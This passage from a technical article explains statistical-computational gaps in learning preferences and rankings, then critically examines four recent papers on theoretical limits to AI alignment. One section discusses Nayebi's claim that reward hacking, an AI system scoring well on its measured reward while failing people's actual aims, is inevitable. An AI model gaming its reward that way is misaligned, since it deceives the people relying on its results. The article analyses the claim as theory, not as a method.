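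The restricted classes are broad. Diakonikolas and Kane observe that nearly all known algorithms for learning yes-or-no rules use statistical queries or can be rewritten to do so. Low-degree polynomials cover many of the best methods for finding structure in random data. For example, counting the triangles in a network means evaluating a degree-3 polynomial, since each triangle is a product of three connections. Wein lists dozens of problems in which polynomials of degree about log n appear to succeed and fail at the same points as the best known fast algorithms.

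### The parity test

Both restricted classes leave out *Gaussian elimination*, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, and this makes some problems much harder. For example, suppose a resident accepts a tray only if it holds an odd number of items from a secret list. With d possible items, there are 2^d possible lists. Any two different lists give the same answer on exactly half of all trays, so using an average to test one list gives almost no information about the others. A statistical query algorithm therefore needs exponentially many averages, or exponentially precise ones, to find the secret list.

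The statistical query bound is correct, but the problem is easy because each answer is also an equation about which items are on the list, in arithmetic that tracks only whether numbers are odd or even. A little more than d answers usually determine the list, and Gaussian elimination finds it in about d³ steps. For a thousand items, that takes about a second on a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

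Elimination can fail when even a few answers are wrong, because it combines about d answers and a single error can ruin the result. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that a thousand answers are all right is about 2 in 10^46. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem with wrong answers, called *learning parity with noise*, and researchers use its presumed hardness as an assumption in its own right. Tiegel cautions that its relation to worst-case problems is much less well understood than that of learning with errors.

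Wein describes the same pattern in the task of telling whether equations with three unknowns each have a hidden common solution or random right-hand sides. With n unknowns in total, Gaussian elimination can do this once there are many more than n equations, while low-degree polynomials need about n^(3/2). If a small fixed fraction of the equations are wrong, elimination fails, and theorists believe that n^(3/2) is then the threshold for all fast algorithms. Since people's answers are always noisy, the restricted classes of algorithms might be a reliable guide to learning from people.

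### Counterexamples to the low-degree conjecture

Hopkins turned this hope into a precise conjecture in 2018. An algorithm has to tell whether data are pure noise or contain a hidden pattern. The *low-degree advantage* is the largest gap, over all polynomials of a given degree, between a polynomial's average value on data with the pattern and its average on pure noise, relative to how much its value varies on pure noise. For networks and similar data with n points, Hopkins conjectured that if this advantage stays bounded up to a degree slightly above log n, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably detect the pattern once noise has replaced a fixed fraction of the data. The conjecture also assumed that relabelling the points does not change the pattern's distribution and that the entries of the pure noise are independent.

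*Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture* (Holmgren and Wein, 2020) refuted the original version with an example that exploits its definition of noise, and proposed a repair. The paper also showed that the repaired version would be false without the symmetry condition. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) then gave a counterexample that meets all the conditions and refutes a broader form of the conjecture, in which a higher degree implies a longer running time. The example hides an error-correcting code in a network, and the advantage is exactly zero up to a degree close to n. The broader conjecture therefore predicts that detection takes nearly exponential time, but an algorithm detects the pattern in n^O(log n) steps.

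That running time grows faster than any polynomial, so the polynomial-time form of the conjecture stood for another year. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refutes it with a network containing a pattern that polynomials cannot detect, even at degrees well above log n, but that an algorithm can detect in time proportional to n², the size of the input. The paper is a preprint from July 2026. Mao used ChatGPT models for help with the proofs and then checked them independently.

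The algorithm uses Gaussian elimination despite the noise. It records how each of about √n points connects to a small set of reference points, whose number grows only as log n. These records are so short that, at a low enough noise rate, many contain no errors. The algorithm multiplies entries within each record to expose algebraic relations between the error-free records, and elimination detects those relations. In the parity problem, by contrast, elimination had to combine so many answers that errors were almost certain.

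The halfspace results above don't depend on this conjecture, since they rest on P ≠ NP, on cryptographic and similar assumptions, or on bounds for statistical queries. The counterexamples matter more for claims of hardness supported only by low-degree bounds. Those bounds remain true as statements about polynomials, and Buhai and colleagues still allow that they may count as evidence of hardness. But researchers can no longer conclude from a low-degree bound that all fast algorithms fail just because the problem is noisy and symmetric. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that fast algorithms can detect through noise, but leaves open how to define that structure. Food preferences are unlikely to contain an error-correcting code, so low-degree bounds may still be a good guide to how hard they are to learn, though this is a judgement that hasn't been proved.

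### If P equals NP

If P equals NP, most of these computational obstacles disappear. Counting how many answers a set of weights mispredicts is quick, so finding the weights that mispredict the fewest would also be quick, even when the resident's mistakes follow no pattern. The kitchen could then come within ε of opt from order d/ε² answers, as a learner with unlimited time does. It could also quickly compute Kemeny rankings and find the smallest set of preference orders. Planted clique and learning with errors would become easy because checking a proposed hidden group or secret vector is quick.

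The bounds for statistical queries and low-degree polynomials would remain true, but they would show only the limits of those methods, as the statistical query bound for error-free parity already does. The kitchen would still need eleven answers to learn whether the resident prefers soup or fish.

A proof that P differs from NP would make the NP-hardness results unconditional. The results that rely on the hardness of lattice problems or planted clique would remain conditional, because those problems could still turn out to be easy. The proof would also leave open whether a fast learner could use some rule other than weights to predict the answers of a resident who makes arbitrary mistakes.

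## Gaps between what the data allow and what fast algorithms achieve

The hardest cases for learning a resident's weights encode logical formulas or cryptographic secrets, and nobody expects her food preferences to do that. Theorists have also suspected statistical-computational gaps in a more ordinary task, ranking a long list of options from noisy comparisons. Better algorithms have since narrowed one of these gaps and closed another, and the evidence for a few others has grown stronger.

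Suppose a caterer with n recipes supplies many care homes. For each pair of recipes, it asks one randomly chosen resident which she would rather have. It wants to use these answers to estimate, for every pair, the probability that a resident prefers one recipe to the other.

### An order without scores

The Bradley-Terry model derives all these probabilities from a single reward for each recipe. *Strong stochastic transitivity* assumes only that the recipes can be ranked from best to worst so that, if A ranks above B, then P(A over C) ≥ P(B over C) for every recipe C. Bradley-Terry probabilities always meet this condition, because a recipe's chance of beating C rises with its reward.

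Other probabilities meet the condition without coming from any set of rewards. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) give the example of a car buyer in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*. If one car goes at least 10 kilometres further on a litre of fuel, she always chooses it. Otherwise she usually chooses the more comfortable car. Cars 1 to 4 go 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and comfort decreases from car 1 to car 4.

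| Comparison | Deciding factor | Chance of choosing the first car |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 or car 2 | Comfort | 75% |
| Car 3 or car 4 | Comfort | 62.5% |
| Car 1 or car 3 | Comfort | 87.5% |
| Car 2 or car 4 | Fuel | 100% |

Her choices can't depend only on the difference between two scores. If they did, s₁ − s₂ would have to be larger than s₃ − s₄, because she prefers car 1 to car 2 more reliably than car 3 to car 4. Adding s₂ − s₃ to both sides gives s₁ − s₃ > s₂ − s₄, so she would choose car 1 over car 3 at least as reliably as car 2 over car 4. But she chooses car 1 over car 3 less reliably than car 2 over car 4.

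Shah and colleagues prove that with four or more options, some sets of strongly transitive choice probabilities differ from those of every single-score model by at least a fixed amount on average. More data will not make such a model fit. They also cite experiments that favour strong transitivity, the weaker assumption. Ballinger and colleagues found in 1997 that their data were inconsistent with every single-score formula they tried, but that strong transitivity "usually survives scrutiny".

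*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) also defines two weaker conditions. Suppose residents choose soup over fish 70% of the time and fish over curry 80% of the time. Strong transitivity then requires them to choose soup over curry at least 80% of the time, *moderate* transitivity at least 70%, and *weak* transitivity at least 50%. Even weak transitivity rules out cycles like the earlier one among soup, fish and curry. Statisticians can test for violations of it, although *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) points out that the theory behind existing tests assumes no two options are exactly evenly matched.

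Shah and colleagues prove that the two weaker conditions, moderate and weak transitivity, help little with estimating the probabilities. Even a learner with unlimited computing power has a worst-case error almost as large as if it assumed nothing. Suppose the recipes fall into a better half and a worse half. Residents are indifferent between recipes in the same half, and the chance that they prefer a given better recipe to a given worse one may be anything from 50% to 100%. Moderate transitivity holds whatever those chances are, so the learner can't use an answer about one pair to learn about another, and one answer is too little to estimate a probability. Strong transitivity links the pairs, because a higher-ranked recipe must do at least as well as a lower-ranked one against any third recipe.

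### What an unlimited learner achieves

We measure the *total error* by squaring the difference between each estimated probability and the true one, then summing over all n² ordered pairs. Shah and colleagues prove that with one comparison per pair, the best possible worst-case total error is on the order of n, up to a factor of log² n. That is roughly 1/n per pair, the same rate as for one-score models, even though strong transitivity allows far more possible sets of probabilities.

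With 10,000 recipes, the caterer needs about 50 million comparisons. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total squared error is then 10,000 across 100 million entries, so a typical estimate is off by one percentage point.

The method that reaches this rate tries every possible order of the recipes. For each order, it finds the table of probabilities that fits the answers best while staying consistent with that order, and it keeps the best-fitting table overall. Fitting a table to one order is quick, but the number of orders for 10,000 recipes has 35,660 digits.

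### The gap narrows

The obvious fast method ranks recipes by how many comparisons they win. Suppose residents always prefer recipe A to each of 100 rivals but prefer recipe B to them only half the time, and A and B do equally well against the rest. On average, A wins 50 more comparisons than B. But over nearly 10,000 comparisons each, chance can easily shift the difference between their counts by 70, so the method often ranks B above A. If it counted only comparisons with those 100 rivals, A would have 100 wins and B about 50, give or take 5, so it would almost never make this mistake. A better algorithm therefore has to find the informative comparisons without trying every possible ranking.

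Carpentier and Verzelen (2025), in *Statistical and computational challenges in ranking*, trace the progress of fast algorithms under strong transitivity. The figures below are for 10,000 recipes and ignore constant and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Total error | Value for n = 10,000 | Typical error in a probability | Multiple of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting wins | n^(3/2) | 1,000,000 | 10 points | 100 |
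| Comparing results against blocks of rivals | n^(5/4) | 100,000 | 3.2 points | 10 |
| Using patterns shared by many recipes | n^(7/6) | 46,000 | 2.2 points | 4.6 |
| Searching all orders (slow) | n | 10,000 | 1 point | 1 |

The block method sorts the rivals roughly by their total wins, groups those of similar strength, and compares recipes by their combined results against each group. Liu and Moitra pointed out in 2020 that this method considers recipes two at a time and so misses patterns that many recipes share. They used clustering to bring the total error close to n^(7/6), with slightly more than one comparison per pair. Pilliat, Carpentier and Verzelen (2023), in *Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time*, reached n^(7/6) up to logarithmic factors with a single comparison per pair.

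For 10,000 recipes, the constants and logarithms could matter more than the gap. The guarantee for the exhaustive search includes a factor of log² n, which is about 85 here. The theorems therefore don't establish that a learner with unlimited computation would do better than the fast algorithm on this list, only that its guaranteed error grows more slowly.

The gap is also smaller when comparisons are scarce. If the caterer collects only m comparisons per recipe, the rates that Carpentier and Verzelen list for fast and unlimited learners differ by a factor of m^(1/6), which is about 2.2 for 100 comparisons per recipe. Extra data can also close the gap. By the rate that Pilliat and colleagues prove, a fast algorithm with about six comparisons per pair can rank 10,000 recipes as accurately as an unlimited learner with one.

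Fast algorithms reach the optimal rate for some kinds of strongly transitive probabilities, including those that come from one-score models. Carpentier and Verzelen write that whether a fast algorithm can reach it for all of them "remains an important open problem". The conjecture that no fast algorithm can is based on the persistent gap between the optimal rate and the rate that known fast algorithms achieve, but a similar conjecture about a related model turned out to be false.

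### A conjectured gap that an algorithm closed

Suppose the caterer instead asks each of d residents whether she would eat each of the n recipes. The *isotonic model* assumes that the recipes can be ranked so that every resident finds a higher recipe at least as acceptable as a lower one. It assumes nothing about how residents compare with one another. Strong transitivity is a special case in which each recipe is compared with rival recipes instead of being judged by residents, and the rivals are also ordered.

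Flammarion and colleagues showed in 2019 that a learner with unlimited computation can reconstruct the table of probabilities with a total error on the order of n^(4/3) when n and d are equal. Their fast algorithm had an error on the order of n^(3/2), which is larger by a factor of n^(1/6), or about 4.6 for 10,000 recipes. Researchers widely conjectured that no fast algorithm could close this gap, but Pilliat and colleagues later found one that does, up to logarithmic factors, for any number of recipes and residents. Under strong transitivity, a gap of n^(1/6) still remains.

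For each pair of recipes, their algorithm tracks how strong the evidence is that one belongs above the other. In each round, it takes a group of recipes that it can't yet order but has already placed above some recipes and below others.

The algorithm first drops the residents whose answers contain almost no information about the order of recipes within the group. If a resident accepts the recipes above the group about as often as those below it, she must also accept every recipe in the group at about the same rate.

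Thousands of residents may remain, and the answers about any two recipes do not show which residents distinguish better recipes from worse ones. The answers about the whole group of recipes can show this, because the residents who distinguish them tend to favour the same recipes. The algorithm uses a standard matrix calculation to find the pattern along which the answers about the group vary most. It then compares recipes by a weighted average of the residents' answers, giving the most weight to the residents who contribute most to the pattern, and updates its record. Each resident's weight thus depends on her answers about every recipe in the group, information that a method comparing two recipes at a time doesn't use.

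Carpentier and Verzelen explain why a single pattern captures so much. Every table that fits the isotonic model contains a block in which some recipes all beat chance by at least a certain amount with some of the residents. The largest such block accounts for all the variation in the table, up to logarithmic factors and a negligible remainder.

The algorithm is also optimal for ranking. Here the error is the difference between the true table in its correct order and the same table in the estimated order, so swapping two nearly identical recipes adds little to it. When n and d are equal, the best possible ranking error is on the order of n^(7/6).

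Some tables prevent even a learner with unlimited computation from doing better. One such table has 10,000 residents and 10,000 recipes, with the recipes split into about 22 tiers of roughly 460. In each tier, half the recipes are slightly better than the rest, but only for about 2,150 residents, who differ from tier to tier. Even summed over those residents, a recipe's advantage is no larger than the noise in its total. The learner would also have to know which residents matter, and a tier has too few recipes to identify them.

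A guarantee that covers every isotonic table therefore cannot be better than n^(7/6). To achieve a smaller bound under strong transitivity, a fast algorithm would have to use the order of the rivals, which the isotonic model does not include.

### Recipes that residents find interchangeable

Some tables of probabilities should be easier to estimate than others. If residents have no preference among 9,900 of the 10,000 recipes, and each of the other 100 has the same chance of beating any of them, there is little to learn. Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016), in *Feeling the Bern*, call such a group an *indifference set*. Under strong transitivity, a learner that knows the sizes of these sets in advance can get the total error down to the order of n − k, up to logarithms, where n is the number of recipes and k is the size of the largest set. In this example, the error is on the order of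 100 instead of 10,000.

Shah and colleagues show that, with unlimited computing power, a learner without this advance knowledge can stay within a logarithmic factor of the informed learner on every table. They also give a fast algorithm that stays within a factor of √n, up to logarithms. If the planted clique conjecture is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor much below √n.

Suppose that among n recipes, k always beat k others, and every other comparison is a coin toss. A learner that finds these 2k recipes can keep its total error on the order of k, while one that misses them and predicts even odds everywhere has an error on the order of k². Finding them is much like finding a fully connected group hidden in a random network, which no known fast algorithm can do when k is well below √n.

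Even with unlimited computing power, the exhaustive search that is optimal in the worst case can have an error nearly n times that of the informed learner. By this standard, it is no better than ignoring the data and predicting even odds for every pair. Shah and colleagues fix this by making the search favour tables with a large indifference set. Their fast algorithm orders the recipes by win count, finds the largest group whose counts are too close to separate reliably, and shuffles that group at random before fitting the table. The shuffle prevents the fit from amplifying chance differences in the counts.

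This bound leaves the earlier question open. A fast algorithm could be optimal in the worst case, with a total error of order n on every strongly transitive table, but still do much worse than the informed learner on tables with a large indifference set.

### Ordering by similarity

Sometimes the data show only how similar pairs of items are. Arranging items along a line from such data is called *seriation*, which archaeologists first used to put graves in chronological order. A caterer might use it to arrange recipes from mild to spicy after asking people how similar pairs of recipes taste.

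*Computational barriers for permutation-based problems, and cumulants of weakly dependent random variables* (Even, Giraud and Verzelen, 2025) studies a simple version in which each pair of items has a similarity of λ if the two are within ρ places of each other in the true order, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees every similarity once, with normally distributed noise of variance 1, and has to reconstruct the true similarities.

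Suppose there are 10,000 recipes and ρ is 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner with unlimited computing power succeeds once λ is about 0.1, while the known fast algorithms need λ to be about 1. When λ is 0.1, these algorithms would need about a hundred measurements of every pair to make up for the signal being ten times weaker.

When λ is 0.1, a single measurement is nearly all noise. A fast algorithm could instead compare two recipes by checking whether they resemble the same other recipes. Two neighbours have about 200 similar recipes in common, but these add only about 2 to the measure of overlap, whose noise is about 100. The unlimited learner avoids this problem by testing each complete order against all the measurements at once.

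Even and colleagues prove that low-degree polynomials fail wherever the known fast algorithms do, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier lower bounds covered models in which each item's position is independent of the others. In a true ordering, positions are dependent because no two items can share one, and this had blocked the proof. The result is still only a low-degree bound, but the hidden pattern is a simple band of similar items, unlike the patterns in the counterexamples to the low-degree conjecture.

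### What the caterer wants to know

The caterer may not need the whole table of probabilities, and changing the goal can create or remove a gap. In the isotonic model, for example, the caterer might only want to know whether every resident is equally likely to accept or refuse every recipe. A fast test can add up all the answers, or look for a recipe or resident with an unusually high total. A slow test can also search every combination of recipes and residents for a block with unusually many acceptances.

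Carpentier and Verzelen measure the total strength of the differences as a sum of squares, like the total error. When n and d are equal, the slow test detects differences whose total strength is on the order of n^(3/4), while low-degree polynomials need a total strength of about n. For 10,000 recipes, these totals are 1,000 and 10,000.

Ranking the recipes has no gap, even though detecting differences does, because the hard cases for detection involve very small differences. If the total strength of the differences is below 10,000, even a completely wrong order produces a ranking error of at most a few times 10,000. The best possible ranking error in the worst case is about 46,000, so these cases do not affect the ranking rate.

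Asking a coarser question can remove a gap. Suppose the caterer wants to separate the pairs in which at least 80% of residents prefer the first recipe from those in which at most 60% do, and doesn't mind how the other pairs are labelled. *Optimal level set estimation for non-parametric tournament and crowdsourcing problems* (Graf, Carpentier and Verzelen, 2024) gives a fast algorithm for this task. Under strong transitivity, it mislabels on the order of n/h² pairs, where n is the number of recipes and h is half the distance between the two thresholds, and no learner can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. With h = 0.1 and 10,000 recipes, that is about a million of the 100 million ordered pairs, or 1%. If the caterer instead estimated all the probabilities with the best fast algorithm and then applied a threshold, the guaranteed limit on mislabelled pairs would be about 4.6%.

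Graf and colleagues show that there is no gap in estimating probabilities that take only a fixed number of different values. Any gap under strong transitivity can therefore arise only when a table combines differences of many sizes.

The table below gives the rates, up to constants and logarithmic factors, for n recipes, with n residents in the isotonic model and one answer per entry. The detection rates are how strong the differences must be to be detected, and the other rates are errors.

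| Task | Unlimited learner | Fast algorithms | Is there a gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect any differences, isotonic model | n^(3/4) | n | Probably, on low-degree evidence |
| Rank, isotonic model | n^(7/6) | n^(7/6) | No |
| Estimate the probabilities, isotonic model | n^(4/3) | n^(4/3) | No |
| Rank or estimate the probabilities, strong transitivity | n | n^(7/6) | Unknown |
| Label pairs above or below a threshold, strong transitivity | n/h² | n/h² | No |
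| Match a learner that knows the indifference sets | Constant factor | Factor of √n | Yes, if the planted clique conjecture is true |

### Incomplete rankings

The form of the answers can also make a calculation slow. Suppose a resident sorts twenty recipes into ten she likes and ten she doesn't. In the *Plackett-Luce model*, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, she picks her favourite from all twenty by the Boltzmann formula, then her favourite from those left, and so on. The probability of her answer is the sum of the probabilities of the about 1.3 × 10^13 complete rankings that agree with it.

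A common shortcut breaks her answer into a hundred pairs, each with one recipe she likes and one she doesn't, and treats them as independent comparisons even though they all come from one ranking. Khetan and Oh (2016) report in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* that the resulting estimates can be wrong even with unlimited data. Keeping only the pairs that cause no bias discards much of the information, and some answers have no such pairs.

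Khetan and Oh propose an intermediate method that breaks answers into larger pieces, such as the statement that every recipe in one set beats every recipe in another. A setting limits how complex the pieces can be. More complex pieces take more computing but preserve more information, so the learner needs fewer answers. In a simulation with a fixed accuracy target, a larger sample let the method use simpler pieces and finish sooner.

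However, some of this computation is needed only because of the formula and could be avoided. Khetan and Oh note that Plackett-Luce rankings have the same distribution as the order in which independent random timers go off. The probability that all ten liked recipes come before the ten disliked ones is therefore a single integral over the time when the first disliked recipe's timer goes off. A computer can evaluate that integral in a fraction of a second, without listing any rankings.

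## Theorems said to set intrinsic limits on alignment

The limits described so far apply to particular learning problems, such as ranking recipes or predicting one resident's answers. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 claim limits on AI alignment as a whole, the task of making AI systems act as people want. Their theorems depend on the same six kinds of assumption as the figure of eleven answers in the kitchen example, from the candidate set to the class of algorithms. Their significance also depends on whether they cover all human wants or only show that some difficult case exists.

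### Agreement among many agents

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. In its model, N agents, some human and some AI, consider M objectives, each of which gives every possible state of the world a value between 0 and 1. The agents have different information about the true state and may start from different beliefs. They exchange messages until, for every objective, any two of them expect values within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ.

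According to Nayebi's main lower bound, for some objectives and starting beliefs, every method of communication needs on the order of M·N²·log(1/ε) bits, however much computing power the agents have. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable".

An earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), proves a lower bound on how many bits agents must exchange to agree. Each agent privately holds a random number, and the objective is proportional to the sum of all the numbers. If two agents already know everyone else's numbers and one sends the other t bits, the recipient can distinguish at most 2^t ranges for the sender's number, so the two agree to within ε with probability at most 2ε·2^t. To agree with probability at least 1 − δ, they therefore need at least log₂((1 − δ)/2ε) bits, which is about 5.6 when ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05.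 The proof then adds up this minimum over all pairs of agents and all objectives.

That last step counts some bits more than once, because one message can help many pairs to agree. Suppose nine of ten agents each round their number to one of 500 levels and send the result to the tenth, using 9 bits each. The tenth adds all ten rounded numbers and sends the total back to the nine, using 13 bits each time. All ten now agree to within 0.01, after 198 bits. Adding 5.6 bits for each of the 45 pairs would wrongly imply that they need about 250. The argument is sound if we count each agent in only one pair, but the bound then grows in proportion to N. The 2025 proof therefore doesn't support the factor N², though other objectives might still require it.

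Even with the N² factor, the bound is modest for ordinary values. With 1,000 objectives, ten agents and ε = 0.01, it is 1,000 × 100 × 6.64, or about 660,000 bits, up to a constant factor. That is 83 kilobytes, or about 15,000 words of plain text.

The number of bits required becomes prohibitive when there are very many objectives. At the same rate, each agent's share is about 66 bits per objective. Someone who answered one yes-or-no question a second through a forty-year career would supply about 290 million bits, enough for about four million objectives. Nayebi points out that there could be as many objectives as states, and the number of states can grow exponentially. A separate objective for every combination of 40 yes-or-no features would mean about a trillion objectives and a bound of 91 terabytes.

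The theorem does not settle the factual question of whether human values are like this. In the proof, each objective depends on its own private information, so agreeing on one doesn't help with the next. If a thousand objectives all depended on the same ten unknown facts, agreeing on those facts would settle every objective. Nayebi therefore recommends compressing the list of objectives and looking for a small set that people can agree on, and notes that the "No-Free-Lunch" result does not rule out alignment.

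The framework also leaves out much of the difficulty of learning what people want. Each objective is the same function for every agent, so the agents disagree only about the state of the world. A person's wants can enter only as an unknown part of that state. The framework measures success by agreement, but agents can agree while all of them are wrong. It also makes the problem easier by assuming that people update their beliefs perfectly and report their expectations honestly.

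### Large worlds and limited agents

Nayebi also proves that agreement is always possible. The agents take turns reporting what they expect. As long as two of them disagree, somebody soon hears a surprising report and rules out some states. With D states, this can happen at most on the order of N·D times before a single starting belief could account for everyone's views. The agents adopt that belief, and a theorem that Scott Aaronson proved in 2005 guarantees that further messages bring them together. The total is at most on the order of

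M·N²·D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages.

Nayebi calls the upper and lower bounds closely matched "up to polynomial terms". In the example with 1,000 objectives and ten agents, setting δ = 0.05 makes the second term of the upper bound alone 4 × 10^22, while the lower bound is 660,000 bits. The number of bits needed could be anywhere in between.

A stronger lower bound, on the order of M·N²·(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, does grow with the number of states. Here ν measures how far apart the agents' starting beliefs are. With a million states and ν = 0.1, the example would take about 10^10 bits, or 1.25 gigabytes. With 2^40 states, it would take more than a petabyte. However, like the bounds for statistical queries, this bound covers only certain methods. The agents must first find a common starting belief by solving a particular set of equations, and no bit may change the relative likelihood of two states by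 more than a constant factor. The bound does not depend on any conjecture about computation.

Agents with limited computing power may take far longer to agree. Nayebi considers two agents who share a starting belief, have one objective and need only agree to within 0.5, half the time, and calculates an upper bound on the number of steps that is about 19 trillion digits long. One particular method is guaranteed to finish within that bound, but it may finish sooner, and faster methods may exist.

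The paper proves a lower bound for methods in which agents prepare by sampling from each other's beliefs. If two agents' beliefs differ only about a state whose probability is around e^(−D), they need on the order of e^D samples to detect the difference. Nayebi concludes from this that reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its measured reward but fails to do what people wanted, is "globally inevitable".

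This conclusion also requires an assumption about the stakes. Since every objective lies between 0 and 1, a difference in belief of e^(−D) changes the expected value by at most about that amount. Agents can miss a difference that small and still meet any ordinary standard of agreement. Rare states matter when they are catastrophic, but then the scale must include the catastrophe. Everyday differences take up less of that scale, so agents must agree to within a much smaller ε to detect them. Nayebi's practical advice, to concentrate oversight on the states where errors would be dangerous, makes sense whether or not reward hacking is inevitable.

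### A bias that data may never reveal

The working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) studies feedback that is biased in some situations. In the kitchen example, suppose the resident's answers lean slightly towards one dish on a fraction α of evenings and are random on the rest. The kitchen considers two possible worlds, which differ only in what she wants on the evenings when her answers lean. If it follows the best plan for the wrong world, it loses an average of γ units of reward per evening.

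The theorem applies the two-point method. Suppose her answers favour one dish with probability ½ + ε in the first world and ½ − ε in the second. Each informative answer then contributes a KL divergence of

κ = 4ε·artanh(2ε) = 2ε·ln[(1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε)].

Over n evenings, the kitchen gets nα informative answers on average, so the total divergence is at most nακ. Every learner therefore picks the wrong world with probability at least ¼exp(−nακ) in one of the two worlds. Since a wrong choice costs γ, its expected loss is at least

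(γ/4)·exp(−nακ).

With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, κ is about 0.081. Reducing the loss to 1% of γ then takes at least about 4,000 evenings, of which only forty are informative. After 10,000 evenings the bound is below 0.01% of γ. This is an ordinary sample-complexity bound that vanishes as data accumulate, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*. The count n must include evenings when the kitchen asks nothing, because a kitchen that could choose its evenings would need far fewer.

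Gaikwad also gives a positive result for the case where someone tells the kitchen which evenings are informative. The kitchen can then take a majority vote over those evenings alone. In the example, 230 informative answers are enough to reduce the expected loss to 1% of γ, and collecting them takes about 23,000 evenings.

The definitions in the September 2025 version of the paper, however, describe a different problem from the one these formulas solve. The following check is not in Gaikwad's paper. An answer favours the *truly better* option with probability ½ + ε in the first world and ½ − ε in the second. The paper's example also reverses which option is better. Both changes together cancel out:

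| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Dish she prefers | Fish | Soup |
| Chance that she asks for the dish she prefers | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that she asks for fish | 60% | 60% |

The kitchen sees only what she asks for, which has the same distribution in both worlds, so the divergence between them is zero rather than nακ. As with the polite resident, this is a failure of identifiability that no number of answers can remove. Under any plan, the kitchen's losses in the two worlds add up to γ, so it loses at least γ/2 in one of them. Tossing a coin on the affected evenings gives a loss of exactly γ/2 in each world.

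Under these definitions, the lower bound remains true but greatly understates the problem, and the positive result fails. Knowing which evenings are affected doesn't help, because the majority vote gives the same result in both worlds. Gaikwad's proof compares how often the answers are *correct*, which the kitchen cannot observe without already knowing what she wants.

Changing the definitions to fit the formulas removes the bias. If she asks for the dish she prefers 60% of the time in both worlds, her answers differ between the worlds and both theorems hold, but she is then a noisy but honest respondent. If instead her preference stays the same and only the direction of the bias changes, the same plan is best in both worlds and γ is zero.

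Gaikwad suggests estimating the strength of the bias from comparisons that someone has separately adjudicated. This could resolve the ambiguity by adding a second feedback channel, provided the adjudicators don't share the bias. The paper lists its assumptions that cases are independent and that the bias is constant as limitations, but doesn't list the problem of identifiability.

### The Alignment Trilemma

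In *Position*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue that no RLHF system can be at once representative (capturing the values of a diverse population), tractable (needing only a polynomial amount of data and computation) and robust (working even under attacks and changed circumstances). They claim that being both representative and robust at a global scale takes on the order of 2^d operations, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a context.

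The main text states this bound without deriving it, and the formal definitions suggest a weaker conclusion. A policy counts as representative if the learner's estimate of its average value across the population is accurate to within ε. For values between 0 and 1, estimating one policy's average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes at most about 18,400 randomly chosen people, and estimating a thousand policies at once would take about 53,000, whatever the size of the population. If people can report how much they value a policy, the definition therefore doesn't require the 10 million to 100 million samples that Sahoo and colleagues say are needed for true global representation.

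If people can only compare options, the feedback channel is an obstacle because pooled comparisons may not determine an average. But this limit is information-theoretic, not computational.

The definition also sets a low standard for representing people. A policy that ignores a minority, or even one that everyone dislikes, still qualifies if the learner knows its average value accurately. Protecting minorities would require a different measure of success, such as the value to the worst-off group.

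The paper uses "robustness" in two senses. The formal definition requires average value to stay above some minimum with probability 1 − δ when a change in circumstances is drawn at random. For δ = 0.001, about 3,000 random trials would expose, with 95% confidence, a policy that fails more often than this allows. But when Sahoo and colleagues discuss how hard robustness is to achieve, they require good performance under the single worst change. They note that finding this change is NP-hard in general. This limit is computational, and it depends on P ≠ NP and on allowing arbitrary kinds of change.

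NP-hardness alone wouldn't establish the 2^d figure, because P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial time. An exponential bound would need a stronger conjecture or a restricted class of algorithms. For example, if testing one context revealed nothing about the others, a learner limited to testing them one at a time would need on the order of 2^d tests to find one bad context, but real contexts have structure that a learner can use.

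Even a very simple system can meet all three definitions in some cases. Suppose a care home always serves a dish that nearly everyone finds acceptable, whatever the circumstances. It can survey enough people to estimate the dish's average value, and the dish passes the robustness test if the required minimum is low enough. If no policy can stay above the minimum, even an unlimited learner cannot be robust. A trade-off with computing power can arise only between these extremes, and the definitions alone do not show where.

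Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They call their treatment abstract, say that worst-case reasoning may overstate the resources needed in particular settings, and have not tested where current systems fall. They also warn that developers could misuse the result to excuse biased systems, and say that current systems have "vast room for improvement" before they reach any theoretical limit. Their evidence on current practice, such as the use of small and culturally similar groups of annotators, supports that last point and does not depend on the trilemma.

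### The Alignment Trap

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes the broadest of the four claims, that perfect AI safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Yao's argument begins with the "Enumeration Paradox". People use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for good behaviour, but teaching a machine those rules would supposedly require examples that cover them all.

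The paradox does not account for generalisation. If the candidate set is restricted enough, the kitchen can use a finite number of answers to predict nearly all of a resident's choices, including those from menus she has never seen. Yao assumes that human values lack the structure this requires.

Five further arguments support the claim:

| Yao's claim | Type of argument | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
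| Training cannot find a safe system | Geometric | Safe systems have zero volume among all possible networks |
| Nobody can verify safety in feasible time | Computational, if P ≠ NP | Arbitrary systems and an extremely low tolerance for error |
| Data cannot teach a system about rare disasters | Information-theoretic | The learner sees only random real-world events |
| No network can store all the safety rules | Information-theoretic | The rules cannot be compressed enough to fit |
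| Greater capability makes systems less safe | Claim about training | Improving one generally worsens the other |

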